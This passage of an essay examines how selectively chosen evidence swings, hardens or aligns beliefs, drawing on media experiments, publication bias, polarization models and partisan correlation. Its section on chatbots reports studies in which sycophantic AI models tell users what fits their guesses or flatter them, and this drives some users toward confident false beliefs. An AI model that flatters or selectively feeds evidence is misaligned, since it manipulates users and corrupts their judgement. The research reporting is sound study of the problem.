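Some of the press coverage claimed far more than this. *The Independent* described the viewers as "transformed" in a headline that Truth or Fiction criticised. Broockman and Kalla acknowledged that their results might not apply to people who would refuse money to watch another network, so the measured effects are probably larger than they would be among all Fox viewers. They also acknowledged that participants could have recorded Fox and watched it later, which would make the measured effects too small. The main conclusion of *Watching Opposing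 News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, is that sustained exposure to the other side's news taught people facts and moderated their attitudes on the topics covered, instead of hardening them.

### Why committed viewers move so little

Other experiments have found smaller effects, or none, among people with strong habits. Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, in *Media Measurement Matters*, recruited 3,513 American adults in 2018, almost all of whom let a company track their web browsing. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to read two articles labelled as coming from Fox, MSNBC or a cookery channel. The Fox articles argued for conservative education policies, the MSNBC articles for liberal policies, and the cookery articles were about grocery shopping.

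Among the third of people who read the least news, both sets of political articles moved opinions in the expected direction. Among heavier readers, the effects were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. People whose browsing leaned strongly one way changed little, and mostly in response to articles from their own side. These results differ from those of the Fox experiment, but two articles in one sitting are a much weaker treatment than a month of television.

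Longer experiments on social media give mixed results. *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) summarises several. In one, Americans who followed opposing news outlets on Facebook for two months felt less hostile to the other party but kept their political opinions. Another found no effect on hostility or opinions. In a third, Republicans who spent a month following an automated Twitter account that reposted liberal messages became more conservative, while Democrats who saw conservative messages didn't change. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that showing Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources didn't make their attitudes less polarised.

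The tram example suggests that committed people may move less simply because they have heard more. Suppose a committed supporter has heard all ten facts in the tram's favour and none against, so their odds are 1,024 to 1. The newspaper column's eight facts bring them down to 4 to 1, or 80%, and a survey that asked only which side they were on would record no change. The same column would take someone with no opinion to 0.4%, even if the supporter were just as naive about selection. So weak effects among committed viewers don't show that those viewers are stubborn or good at discounting one-sided sources.

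If this explanation is right, more evidence, or longer exposure to it, should have a larger effect. Bowles and colleagues ran a seven-month experiment with 4,720 people in Türkiye, using social media, a weekly selection of headlines and optional quizzes with rewards. They assigned most participants in the treatment groups to news outlets from the opposite political side. Opponents of the government who received pro-government news became 5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the ruling party. Government supporters who received opposition news became 6 points less likely to say so, but most of them became uncertain instead of moving to the opposition. More than a year after the experiment ended, only the effects of the pro-government news on party attitudes remained. Pro-government outlets covered a wider variety of subjects, and Bowles and colleagues think this helped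 make them persuasive.

Chmel and colleagues tested a different source of selected material, independent creators of short political videos. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and paid some of them, through regular quizzes, to follow five progressive creators for about five months. This group watched roughly sixty videos and moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left, which is modest but more than most campaign advertising achieves. The effect seemed to be largest among those who started out more conservative, though the study was too small to be sure. Unlike most of the Fox viewers, the group kept watching several of the creators' videos a week in the month after the quizzes ended.

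Another group in the same experiment followed creators who rarely mentioned politics, and became slightly more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think these participants spent more time on social media when right-leaning posts were especially common there. Their opinions may have shifted because of posts the researchers hadn't chosen for them.

### Reversals in science

Researchers can also swing collectively from one view to its opposite. In 2005, John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos named this pattern the "Proteus phenomenon", after the Greek sea god who changed shape. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* quotes a description of it as "rapidly alternating extreme research claims and extremely opposite refutations", most often while the evidence on a question is still new. In one case from genetics, the first published study greatly overestimated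 the link between a gene and a trait, and the second underestimated it, compared with the average of all the studies eventually published.

Someone can be confident of one view and then of its opposite because the kind of result that gets selected changes once the first is published. The usual preference for striking results first favours a discovery, then a study that contradicts it.

Suppose that a gene has no effect on a disease, and that each study estimates the effect with a standard error of 1. If a journal will print a first study only when its estimate is significantly above zero, suggesting harm, the estimate has to exceed 1.96, and the estimates that pass average 2.34. Now suppose that the journal will print a second study only if its estimate differs from the first by at least 1.96. After a first estimate of 2.34, that means a second estimate below 0.38, and such estimates average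 −0.57. The published record therefore shows a large harmful effect followed by a small protective one, although every study was done honestly and the true effect is zero.

The term "Proteus phenomenon" has come to cover two patterns, and only one of them is a reversal. *Temporal Changes in Effect Sizes of Studies Comparing Individuals*, a meta-analysis of autism research, uses it for a first result that is unrealistically large because of publication bias. Later results may then simply shrink towards the true value, which could happen even if journals published every study after the first. A reversal requires a preference for publishing results that contradict the first. *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon for Multiple Datasets* describes a way to look for this preference, by testing whether weak early replications are more likely to be published when they point in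 the opposite direction from the first study than when they agree with it.

Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, thinks these reversals are probably more common in basic science than in clinical trials, though they occur in both. He suspects that the pursuit of significant results contributes less to the problem than the number of unpromising ideas researchers test. The two causes work together, since testing many false ideas gives journals more results that are significant by chance to choose from.

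Reversals don't always do lasting harm. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* partly defends the practice because, if each new study has to challenge the current consensus, mistakes attract attention and later studies can correct them. In the gene example, the average of the first two published estimates is 0.89, already much closer to zero than the first estimate. Someone who follows a field for a decade may benefit from these corrections, but a patient or journalist who reads one paper in the first year misses them.

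### How common are swings?

Long-running surveys that reinterview the same people suggest that confident reversals are unusual, although people often give different answers from one interview to the next. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the classic analysis, used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical political question, about thirteen people out of twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten out of twenty expected by chance.

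Converse inferred from the timing of these changes that a minority held firm views and that many others were answering almost at random. On some questions, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers. If people were really being persuaded, first one way and then the other, their answers should have drifted further from where they began as the years passed. Later critics, including Christopher Achen, blamed vague questions for much of the inconsistency, and people's views look far more stable when researchers average several questions on the same subject.

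Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey reached a similar conclusion with more recent data in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They examined 183 questions that the General Social Survey, a large American study, asked the same people three times over four years. Most changes looked like measurement error or short-term movement, with people later returning to their usual position. Lasting change was somewhat more common among young people and on prominent public issues. The Fox viewers, whose opinions had drifted back within two months, fit this pattern.

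Interviews two years apart would miss someone who changed their mind four times in a fortnight, as the resident did. Most of the questions are also about familiar political issues that people have already heard a good deal about. Alexander's swings were on a subject that was new to him, and each book supplied nearly everything he knew about it. Swings are probably most common when someone researches a subject like that, such as an unfamiliar illness, a distant war or a recent scientific claim. Few surveys follow opinions on these subjects closely enough to count the swings.

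### Evidence that people know they don't have

Alexander's response to unreliable arguments is to ignore them and keep one's previous opinion. On most disputed subjects, people know that there are books they haven't read and studies they have never heard of, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls unpossessed evidence. He argues, by contrast, that if someone has good reason to think this evidence contains something that would undermine their belief, they should hold the belief less firmly, even though they can't say what the undermining fact is.

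The two recommendations conflict when someone's existing opinion came from selected evidence. If the resident adopted Alexander's rule straight after reading the pamphlet, they would ignore the column and remain 97% sure. On Ballantyne's view, they should doubt the 97% as well. Alexander avoids this problem because he falls back on the view of archaeologists, who have seen far more of the evidence than he has, rather than on whatever he believed last. His rule is therefore only as reliable as the opinion it preserves. A Fox viewer who followed it in September 2020 would have dismissed CNN's reports about long COVID and kept an opinion formed with hardly any information on the subject.

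Whether missing evidence should lower one's confidence depends on how it came to be missing, not on how much is missing. Suppose the resident had drawn five of the twenty facts at random and all five happened to favour the tram. Fifteen facts would still be missing, but the five are a fair guide to the rest, so the resident should expect about ten of the fifteen to favour the tram too. A credence of 97% already takes this into account. If the pamphlet's author chose the five, a reader who knows that there are twenty should have a credence of only 54%.

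Someone who can't tell how the evidence reached them can look for other clues. One is whether people who have read much more than they have still disagree. If experts who know all twenty facts are evenly split, the fifteen that the resident hasn't seen must include more evidence against the tram than for it. Another clue is finding incompatible theories convincing, as Alexander did. Anyone convinced by five such theories knows that at least four of the arguments that convinced them were wrong. Checking this takes a few evenings of reading, and someone who finds only one of the theories convincing has less reason to distrust their own judgement.

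Ballantyne's argument doesn't lead to doubt about everything, even though everybody lacks nearly all the evidence on every subject, because people often have good reason to expect the missing evidence to agree with them. Nobody has read every document about Australia, but serious evidence that the country didn't exist would be sensational, and most people would have heard of it. The fact that they haven't is evidence that Australia exists, just as silence was informative when a seller was known to have counted the apples. A reader of *Ages in Chaos* who has never looked for a rebuttal can't make the same inference, because they wouldn't have come across one even if it existed.

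Readers who lower their confidence should return to the level they held before seeing the selected evidence, adjusted for what that evidence is really worth, and not automatically to 50%. Someone who gave Velikovsky's theory a 1% chance and then read eight chosen facts in its favour should go back to a little over 1%. Someone who had thought the tram was as likely as not to have helped should return to about 50%. The argument therefore weakens confident opinions on contested questions, where many people have heard mainly from one side, more than it weakens the ordinary beliefs that people rely on every day.

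Alexander's advice can be right for the person who takes it, but if everyone deferred to the experts, nobody outside a field would notice when the experts had missed something basic. Alexander accepts this and is glad that some people still follow arguments wherever they lead, even though he expects them to be more likely to end up believing in Velikovsky or homeopathy.

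## When does selected evidence fix a view instead of reversing it?

The resident's opinion of the tram swung because none of the four authors was responding to what the resident thought. The newspaper column would have been just as critical of the tram if the resident had already disliked it. A friend who forwards only articles the resident will enjoy does respond to the resident's opinion, so each fact that strengthens that opinion makes the friend more likely to send another of the same kind.

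Suppose a reader starts at even odds and each new fact either doubles or halves the odds that the tram helped. If facts for and against arrive equally often, whatever the reader thinks, a reader who has reached 32 to 1 will eventually return to even odds if they keep reading. Now suppose two-thirds of the facts support whichever side the reader currently favours. A reader at 32 to 1 then has only a 1 in 32 chance of ever returning to even odds. The first few facts largely decide which side each reader ends up on, so two people who start with the same opinion can become confident of opposite conclusions.

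Selected evidence can also harden opinions when the selection doesn't depend on them. If two-thirds of the facts favour the tram whatever the reader thinks, everyone who takes them at face value will end up sure that it helped, including those who began as doubters. So for a view to swing, the slant of the evidence has to change, and something other than the reader's own opinion has to set it. In Enke's experiment, the source showed numbers on the same side as the participant's first guess, so belief shaped the selection only once. Attention, friends and software can repeatedly select evidence that matches a person's current beliefs.

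### Critics and fans of Professor Polder

People can select evidence this way even when they all hear the same thing. In *Ideological Bayesians*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst imagines Professor Polder, whose comments are aggressive half the time and insightful half the time, with no connection between the two. His listeners are Bayesians, meaning they update their credences by the rules of probability. But they can't attend to everything, so each asks only one question about each comment. Polder's critics notice aggression whenever it is there, and otherwise consider whether the comment was insightful. His fans notice insight whenever it is there, and otherwise consider whether the comment was aggressive.

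Before each comment, a critic has a credence of 0.5 that it will be aggressive. If it is, the critic notices and the credence rises to 1. If it isn't, the critic thinks about insight instead, never settles the question of aggression, and stays at 0.5. The critic's average credence is therefore 0.75, so after 100 comments the average critic thinks that about 75 were aggressive, while the average fan correctly estimates about 50. Fans make the same mistake about insight, estimating that about 75 comments were insightful when critics correctly estimate about 50. If "rather aggressive" means that more than 55 of the comments were aggressive, a typical critic is over 99% sure that Polder fits the description, and a typical fan is about 10% sure.

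Weaker habits have a similar effect. If critics check for aggression 90% of the time when it is there and 50% of the time when it isn't, they will estimate about 60 aggressive comments out of 100.

Dorst's listeners are critics or fans from the start. One reader of his post suggested that if noticing aggression makes someone slightly more likely to look for it next time, listeners who begin alike will split into critics and fans by chance.

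The obvious objection is that the critics ignore how their questions were chosen. A critic who always notices aggression when it is there can infer that a comment was not aggressive if they noticed none. Their credence that it was aggressive should then fall to 0, which would lower their estimate to the correct 50. Davis's listener made the same inference about the flips that a speaker left out.

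*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* makes a more general objection to a different paper by Dorst, *Rational Polarization*, in which he argues that people can rationally expect their opinions to move in a particular direction when it is unclear how they should respond to the evidence. According to the reply, anyone with credences about both the answer and the evidence they might receive can't expect such a drift, so a predictable drift is a sign of faulty reasoning. Polder's critics would lose money on bets because of this fault. Before a comment, a critic will sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the comment is aggressive. Afterwards, they will buy it back for a dollar if the comment was aggressive and for 50 cents if it wasn't, so they lose an average of 25 cents per comment.

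Dorst replies that people have little access to their own habits of attention. To spot the pattern, critics would have to ask another question about their own reactions, and in his model they can't ask every question. He expects the disagreement to persist even when the two groups learn about it, though he has no proof.

This reply is better at explaining why the critics don't correct their mistake than at showing that they reason well. But that explanation is enough for the model to show how people who never misread a comment can still polarise. The model also suggests a remedy: choosing the question before hearing the comment. For example, a critic who checked all 100 comments for aggression would get the right answer.

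### When only one side's evidence is strong enough to notice

Nurses on maternity wards quite often believe that a full moon brings more births, though they regularly see evidence against it, according to Compte (2023) in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*. Compte explains how someone with nothing to gain from this belief could come to hold it. In his model, people track evidence on a short scale, for example from −2 to +2. They move up one step for each observation that supports a theory and down one step for each that opposes it, no matter how strong the observation is. Very weak observations move people up and down almost equally often, so on most questions people do better to ignore such observations.

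Ignoring weak evidence misleads people when all the strong evidence supports one side. Suppose that a ward averages 10 births a day, can cope with 12, and has a full moon on three days out of thirty, and a nurse is considering the theory that a full moon raises births by 20%. A full-moon day with 13 births is 1.41 times as probable if the theory is true as if the moon has no effect, and one with 20 births is 4.42 times as probable. A full-moon day with 12 births or fewer is evidence against the theory, but it is only 1.31 times as probable if the moon has no effect. The other days are weaker evidence still. If the nurse ignores anything with a likelihood ratio of 1.31 or less, she will notice only the full-moon days with more than 12 births, all of which support the theory.

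Together, the ignored days are strong evidence against the theory. If the moon has no effect, a ward will typically have about 28 quiet full-moon days and 8 busy ones in a year. The busy days multiply the odds of the theory by about 120, and the quiet ones divide them by about 1,900. Someone who starts at even odds will reach a credence of about 0.06 by counting all these days, but 0.99 by counting only the busy ones.

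Unlike the model of the friend who forwards pleasing articles, Compte's model makes selection depend on how strong the evidence is, not on what the nurse believes, so a sceptical nurse would also come to believe in the effect. Compte thinks many superstitions have this structure. If a supposed cause and its effect are both rare, seeing them together is striking, while seeing either alone is not.

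Nurses would not be misled if they understood that they would remember mostly supporting cases whether or not the theory was true. Looking at the evidence in large batches also helps, since a year's births can give clear evidence even though a single quiet day cannot. Noticing unusually quiet days would help too. A full-moon day with only five births is about 2.6 times as probable if the moon has no effect as if it does, so it is stronger evidence against the theory than a day with 16 births is for it. But nurses may not think about the moon when the ward is calm.

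### Agreeable sources can be useful

Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* that choosing sources that agree with you, usually considered a bias, can be efficient. Their example is someone who wants to know whether energy prices will rise and has to choose a newspaper. A neutral paper is best for a reader with no opinion, but the surer a reader already is, the closer the best paper is to their own view.

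Suppose a reader is 80% confident that prices will rise. One paper always forecasts a rise when prices are going to rise, but also does so 60% of the time when they are going to fall. A rival paper always forecasts a fall when prices are going to fall, but also does so 60% of the time when they are going to rise. If the rival forecasts a fall, the reader's confidence in a rise drops only to 71%, so a reader of the rival will expect a rise whatever it forecasts and be wrong 20% of the time. But if the first paper forecasts a fall, the reader can be certain of it, because that paper never forecasts a fall by mistake. Reading the first paper therefore cuts the chance of being wrong to 12%.

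Brody and colleagues reach their result with quantum probability, a form of probability theory from physics in which the order of the evidence can affect the conclusion. They don't assume the brain is a quantum device. When their reader always picks the best source, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of reports, much faster than with a single fixed source. The reader needs to remember only the latest report.

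The reader chooses sources according to their beliefs, but those beliefs do not become fixed. With the settings from Brody and colleagues' illustrations, a reader who starts at 0.5 and sees ten reports will have a credence of either 0.95 or 0.05, depending only on the tenth. A reader who is nearly sure after nine reports has only about a 1 in 90 chance of getting a contrary tenth one, but it would completely reverse their opinion. Beliefs can still reverse because the reader knows how far each source leans and the sources sometimes report unwelcome news. Brody and colleagues assume that no source is designed to deceive, and warn that this often isn't true in social matters. If the friendly paper's editors forecast a rise whatever the evidence, reading it is useless, and a reader who takes it at face value will only become surer.

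### Learning from the worst critics

Criticism can also harden a belief. In *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* (2025), the blogger Andy Masley describes people who adopt an extreme idea, find that almost everyone who disagrees with them is misinformed or callous, and take this as a sign that the idea is right. Masley thinks they may be correct about their critics but wrong to treat the critics' faults as evidence for the idea.

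Masley gives the example of Marxism. Many people object to it, but few know enough economics to explain what is wrong with the labour theory of value, which traces the value of goods to the work that goes into them. A Marxist will therefore hear mostly bad objections whether or not Marxism is true. When Masley was 17 and left-wing, a conservative acquaintance objected to a nuclear arms deal between the United States and Russia by asking how America would then fight terrorists. Masley mistakenly took this as further evidence that conservatives were wrong.

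He says such conversations should count for nothing, which is very nearly right. Suppose an idea has a serious flaw that one person in fifty could explain. There is still an 82% chance that ten people in a row will fail to mention it, so ten bad objections raise the believer's credence only from 0.5 to 0.55. If ten experts each had a 50% chance of finding such a flaw, their failure to find one would raise the credence above 0.999.

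The more unusual an idea is, the fewer people can criticise it well, so people with extreme views are especially likely to meet bad critics. One reader of the post thought this might explain why public figures often become more extreme, since they see so many poor replies. Poor criticism can also increase mistrust between groups, as each judges the other by its weakest members.

Masley recommends looking for the best critics and ignoring people who don't know the basic facts or who only want to fight for their side. Believers could misuse this advice to dismiss anyone who disagrees as a bad critic. Checking whether critics know the basic facts offers some protection, because both sides can usually agree on what a theory claims. His account relies on people he has known, so it shows how this can happen but not how often.

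### Chatbots that agree

Chatbots provide a clearer test, because researchers can control how they respond to a person's opinion. Search results already depend partly on what the searcher believes. Someone who worries about coffee may search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and find mostly articles about risks. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that Leung and Urminsky found people don't notice that such searches are slanted. A chatbot can also write new material to suit the user. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so chatbots learn to agree too readily, which researchers call sycophancy.

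Batista and Griffiths use probability theory to model a chatbot that responds to a user's guess with examples that would be typical if the guess were right. Suppose a hundred people each guess whether a coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. They think the two are equally likely, so about fifty guess that it favours heads and fifty that it favours tails. The chatbot gives each person flips typical of the coin they guessed, and they treat these as real flips. After one flip, the average credence that the coin favours heads is 0.56 among those who guessed heads, 0.44 among the rest, and still 0.5 across all hundred.

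Evidence that arrives as often as people expect can't move their average credence. Before anyone has stated a guess, the chance that the chatbot will produce a head is 0.5, which is what these people expect from a coin they know so little about, so their average credence stays the same. But each person keeps getting examples that fit their own guess, so the fifty who guessed heads become almost certain that the coin favours heads, and the others become almost certain that it favours tails. Half of them are therefore almost certain of the wrong answer, and they can't tell from the examples, which look just like flips of the coin they have in mind.

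Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. People often guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the true rule, while 40, 6, 18 fits only the true rule.

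| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The default chatbot, which had no instructions about how to choose, did about as much harm as the one told to confirm people's guesses. With a fifth version, told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, 11.8% of people found the rule.

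Random sequences worked better than sequences chosen to contradict the guess. This may be because a contradicting sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "numbers that go up by two" but still fits "numbers that go up". Random sequences don't depend on the guess, so they can rule out several wrong ideas at once. Participants may therefore benefit more from evidence that is independent of their opinion than from evidence that opposes it.

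The puzzle was short and nobody had much at stake, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for beliefs that people care about. More people dropped out before giving a final rating in the random group (16%) than in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed (2%), but too few dropped out to explain such a large gap in confidence.

### Would true facts or a warning help?

Some people have become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. Allan Brooks, for example, came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates such conversations to test two obvious remedies.

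The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and starts with a credence of 0.5. In each round, she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her credence. The bot finds two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and replies with one. In an impartial reply, the bot picks the fact at random. In a flattering reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. The user thinks that every reply is impartial. Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she needs twelve more reports on one side than the other to be 99% sure. Vaccines are in fact safe, and Chandra and colleagues counted how many users became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous at some point in 100 rounds.

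An impartial bot misled users in fewer than 1% of conversations. The more often a bot flattered, the more users it misled, and a bot that flattered in every reply misled half of them. A bot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but less often.

The first remedy, limiting the bot to true facts, helped, but flattery still increased the number of misled users, even when only 10% of replies were flattering. When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, a flattering bot has a 64% chance of finding at least one true fact that supports her, while an impartial bot has a 40% chance of reporting one. If she is almost sure that vaccines are dangerous, most of the facts she hears will support this view when more than about 42% of replies are flattering. Below that level, she will tend to correct her mistake. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that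 real chatbots flatter 50% to 70% of the time. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a mathematical model that builds on this work, also finds a threshold beyond which flattery strengthens whatever view the user started with.

The second remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the bot may flatter her and estimates how often from its replies. She was misled much less often. When most replies were flattery, she noticed and stopped relying on the bot, so her credence stayed near 0.5. She was most vulnerable when 10% to 50% of the replies were flattery, because the bot was then reliable enough for her to keep trusting it. She can reason correctly and still be steered, like the judge who knows the prosecutor's method.

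Her reasoning does limit the damage. If she updates correctly, and every rate of flattery is as likely as she assumes, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. Chandra and colleagues still consider the effect dangerous because, over a billion users, even a small increase in the error rate would affect many people. But the users misled most often were those who didn't know the bot was selecting what to tell them.

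Users who knew that the bot might flatter them were misled more often when it could state only true facts than when it could make things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected truths leave fewer signs of flattery than made-up claims do.

Real users may do worse than simulated ones. Brooks eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but that didn't end his belief. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined logs of real conversations involving delusions, in which 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fitted the logs significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The logs can't rule out other causes, such as events in the users' lives, and they don't show how often ordinary conversations become delusional.

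## Why do people who agree on one issue agree on unrelated ones?

The flattering chatbots slanted the evidence on one subject at a time, but newspapers, parties and groups of friends select evidence on dozens of subjects at once, and often lean the same way on all of them. This might explain partisan correlation, the tendency of people who share one political opinion to share others that have no logical link to it. For example, an American's opinion of abortion predicts their opinion of gun control fairly well, although the two questions seem unrelated.

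### The size of the pattern

*What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (Joshi, 2020) cites a survey in which Simon Cullen asked 406 paid online participants how far they agreed with nine statements, on subjects such as carbon taxes, illegal immigration, the minimum wage and the treatment of African Americans by the police. People who thought illegal immigration was a serious problem tended to oppose gun control, with a correlation of 0.39, ignoring the sign. A correlation of 0 would mean that one answer didn't help predict the other, and 1 that it predicted the other exactly. The correlation between wanting a higher minimum wage and thinking that the police are unfair to African Americans was 0.44, and the strongest, between views on abortion and same-sex marriage, was 0.54. For comparison, the correlation between the height and weight of male students is about 0.4.

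A single left-right scale accounted for 44% of the variation in the nine answers. If the answers had been unrelated, the best possible scale would have accounted for little more than a ninth, or 11%.

Representative surveys over a longer period show a weaker pattern. In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) analysed 47 questions from the American National Election Studies between 1972 and 2004. The average correlation between an answer and the respondent's party was 0.17, so party accounted for only about 3% of the variation in answers. This correlation rose by about 0.05 a decade. Correlations between pairs of issues rose by about 0.02 a decade, according to an earlier version of the paper. In 2004, 85% of Republicans either didn't call themselves conservative or took a non-conservative position on abortion, affirmative action or health insurance.

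Cullen's correlations are probably higher partly because his survey is more recent, his participants were not a random sample, and he asked only about issues that the parties dispute. But the pattern seems to have strengthened since 2004. The Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, by the sociologist Austin Kozlowski, describes his research with James Murphy, which found that Americans' positions on different issues increasingly line up with one another and with their party.

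Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes*, using a measure that covers many issues. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers. If the answers are unrelated and each question splits people evenly, an eighth of the population will hold each combination, and if they are perfectly aligned, everyone will hold one of two. The measure is 0 when people's answers to different questions are no more related than chance would produce, and 1 when any one answer is enough to predict all the others. Across seven issues and party preference, it rose among Americans between 2004 and 2020. The most closely aligned pair in 2004 was abortion and gay rights, but by 2020 it was guns and immigration. Since 2012, adding party preference to any three issues has consistently raised the measure.

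The pattern also appears outside the United States. Iannucci and colleagues examined Twitter discussions of climate, economic policy, education and immigration before Finland's 2023 election. Users' positions on economic policy and immigration were aligned, and the alignment score stayed almost the same when climate and education were added. Twitter users choose to take part, so they may be more partisan than other Finns. In the Finnish parliament, alignment dropped sharply on some subjects in 2020 and 2021, when the government and opposition cooperated during the pandemic.

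### Two newspapers and two questions

Selected evidence can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a town is arguing about whether a new reservoir would lower water bills and whether a new way of teaching children to read works better than the old one. Each question has five facts on each side, and each fact doubles the odds in favour of its side. Someone who knew all ten facts about one of the questions would be 50% confident in each answer.

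The *Herald* reports all five facts in favour of the reservoir and one against. Readers who take this at face value double their odds five times and halve them once, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. The *Herald* covers the reading method in the same way, so its readers are 94% sure of that too. A rival paper, the *Post*, reports five facts against and one in favour on both questions, so its readers end up at 6% on both. In this town, a person's opinion of the reservoir perfectly predicts their opinion of the reading method (a correlation of 1), even though no fact connects the two questions and nobody has reasoned from one to the other.

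If people tossed a coin to choose a newspaper separately for each question, every reader would be just as confident as before, but a quarter of the town would hold each of the four combinations and the correlation would be 0. If 40% of people relied on one paper for everything and the rest tossed a coin for each question, it would be 0.4, about the size of several of Cullen's correlations. (People's answers to surveys are erratic, which weakens correlations, so the real share would have to be larger.)

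The example depends on selection neglect. A reader who knew the *Herald*'s rule and knew that there were five facts on each side would stay at 50%, as would someone who read both papers.

This explanation works whatever the *Herald*'s reasons for favouring both the reservoir and the reading method. If its editor had liked one and disliked the other, its readers would have held that combination just as confidently. So under this explanation, the opinions that go together can differ between countries and change over time, as they did in America between 2004 and 2020. Friends could have the same effect as newspapers, since a community that punishes people for mentioning inconvenient facts, as Davis's Green city does, slants the evidence on every subject in the same direction.

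If newspapers tied to parties cause this pattern, it should be weaker where the media have looser ties to parties. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026) studied one such country by looking at who shared the same news on four issues. The groups that formed on each issue matched the country's ideological blocs only modestly, though more clearly on climate and immigration from 2019 onwards. This fits the prediction, but the study measured the news people shared rather than their beliefs, and it had no comparison country.

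In the experiment with Fox viewers, switching to CNN for a month didn't change which party they identified with. This suggests that the news people watch explains only part of the pattern, though a month may be too short to undo the effects of years of viewing.

### Shared values and party loyalty

Another possibility is that people who share basic values apply them to every issue. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that liberals respond mainly to harm and unfairness, while conservatives respond about equally to harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and the violation of sacred things. A concern for the sacred might make someone oppose both abortion and same-sex marriage, and loyalty to the nation might make them want stricter border controls.

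Joshi thinks this is one of the more promising explanations but doubts Haidt's evidence. On his questionnaire, for example, agreeing that chastity is an important virtue counts as a sign of concern for the sacred, and conservatives agree more often. But chastity is already a conservative cause, so the finding is partly circular. Liberals might score higher if the questionnaire included items about spoiling the environment or wasting food.

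Values also leave many political questions open. Two people who care equally about the poor can disagree about the minimum wage because one thinks it raises incomes and the other thinks it destroys jobs. And people's deepest values probably don't change quickly enough to explain why answers about guns and immigration became so closely aligned in sixteen years. Values seem to explain some pairs of opinions, especially abortion and same-sex marriage, better than they explain the whole set.

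People might instead adopt whatever position their party takes. Joshi quotes a 2003 study by Geoffrey Cohen, in which people's attitudes to a social policy depended almost entirely on which position they were told their party had taken. The party's position outweighed both the policy's content and their own ideology, and it changed what they believed the facts about the policy were. They denied that their party had influenced them, but thought that other people, especially their opponents, would be influenced this way.

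Loyalty of this kind can produce partisan correlation without any selected evidence, because a voter needs to know only the party's position. It also explains why opinions on the environment, which hardly divided the parties in the early 1970s, were much more closely linked to party by 2004. Baldassarri and Gelman have another explanation for such links. They think that most voters kept their opinions while the parties moved apart, which made it easier for people to choose the party that suited them. Choosing a party this way raises the correlation between party and each issue but leaves the correlations between issues unchanged, which is roughly what happened until 2004. The later rise in correlations between issues is harder to explain unless people changed some of their opinions to fit their party.

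Parties may have little reason to discourage voters from aligning their opinions across issues. In the model of party competition in *Divide and Diverge* (2024), closer alignment moves the parties' platforms further apart and benefits both parties, even if opinion on each issue is no more divided than before.

How closely people follow politics also seems to matter. Baldassarri and Gelman found that the correlations grew faster among wealthier and politically sophisticated voters. Joshi cites work by Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, who found that Americans' views on religious questions, such as abortion, are only loosely tied to their views on race and the economy. The exception is white Americans with the most education and related advantages, whose views line up on a single left-right scale. If people learned from parties or the news which views go together, those who pay the most attention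 would learn it best, which would explain this pattern. But the pattern might also arise because well-informed people are better at working out what their values imply.

### Mistrust without hidden evidence

In the newspaper example, editors leave facts out. But James Owen Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor show in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) that people can form factions with highly correlated beliefs even when everyone reports everything they find. In *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* (2020), Davis explains their model and re-creates it with a slightly simpler rule for mistrust.

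Each simulated person faces three unrelated choices between an action A, which works half the time, and an action B, which is slightly better or slightly worse. In Davis's version, B works either 51% or 49% of the time. B is better in all three cases, but nobody knows this, and everyone starts each question with a random credence that B is better. In each round, those who think B is better try it 50 times and report how often it worked. The others stick with A and learn nothing from it, because they already know how well it works.

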